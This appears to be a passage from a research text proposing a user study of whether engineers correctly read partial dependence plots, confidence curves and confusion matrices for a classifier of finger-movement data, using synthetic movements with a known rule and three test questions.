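No published study appears to have tested whether people who see PD plots, confidence curves and confusion matrices together reach correct conclusions about features. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues did not run a user study of XMTC, and the small tests of confusion-matrix tools measured how well people compared classifiers or explored errors.

Interviews and think-aloud sessions are good for discovering how people misread a display, but not for estimating how often they do. If one reader in five makes a certain mistake, there is a 33% chance that none of five participants will make it (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Estimating its frequency requires questions with known answers and many more readers.

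Artificial finger movements with a known rule, useful for testing PD curves, could test their readers as well. The middle finger's opening speed might determine the object, while the ring finger moves with it but has no influence of its own. Once researchers had found out by experiment which channels a classifier uses, they could give one group of engineers all three displays and another group only the confusion matrix and confidence curves, and ask both groups:

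1. Which finger changes the model's prediction when the others stay the same?
2. Which fingers carry information about the object in the recordings?
3. Would making a person open the middle finger faster change which object they want?

Engineers can't answer the third question from the displays alone, so "cannot tell" would have to be an option. Some engineers could also receive PD plots from two models that differ only in random seed, labelled "early" and "late". The share who invented a reason for the difference would show how often people mistake random variation between training runs for a change in what the model has learned.
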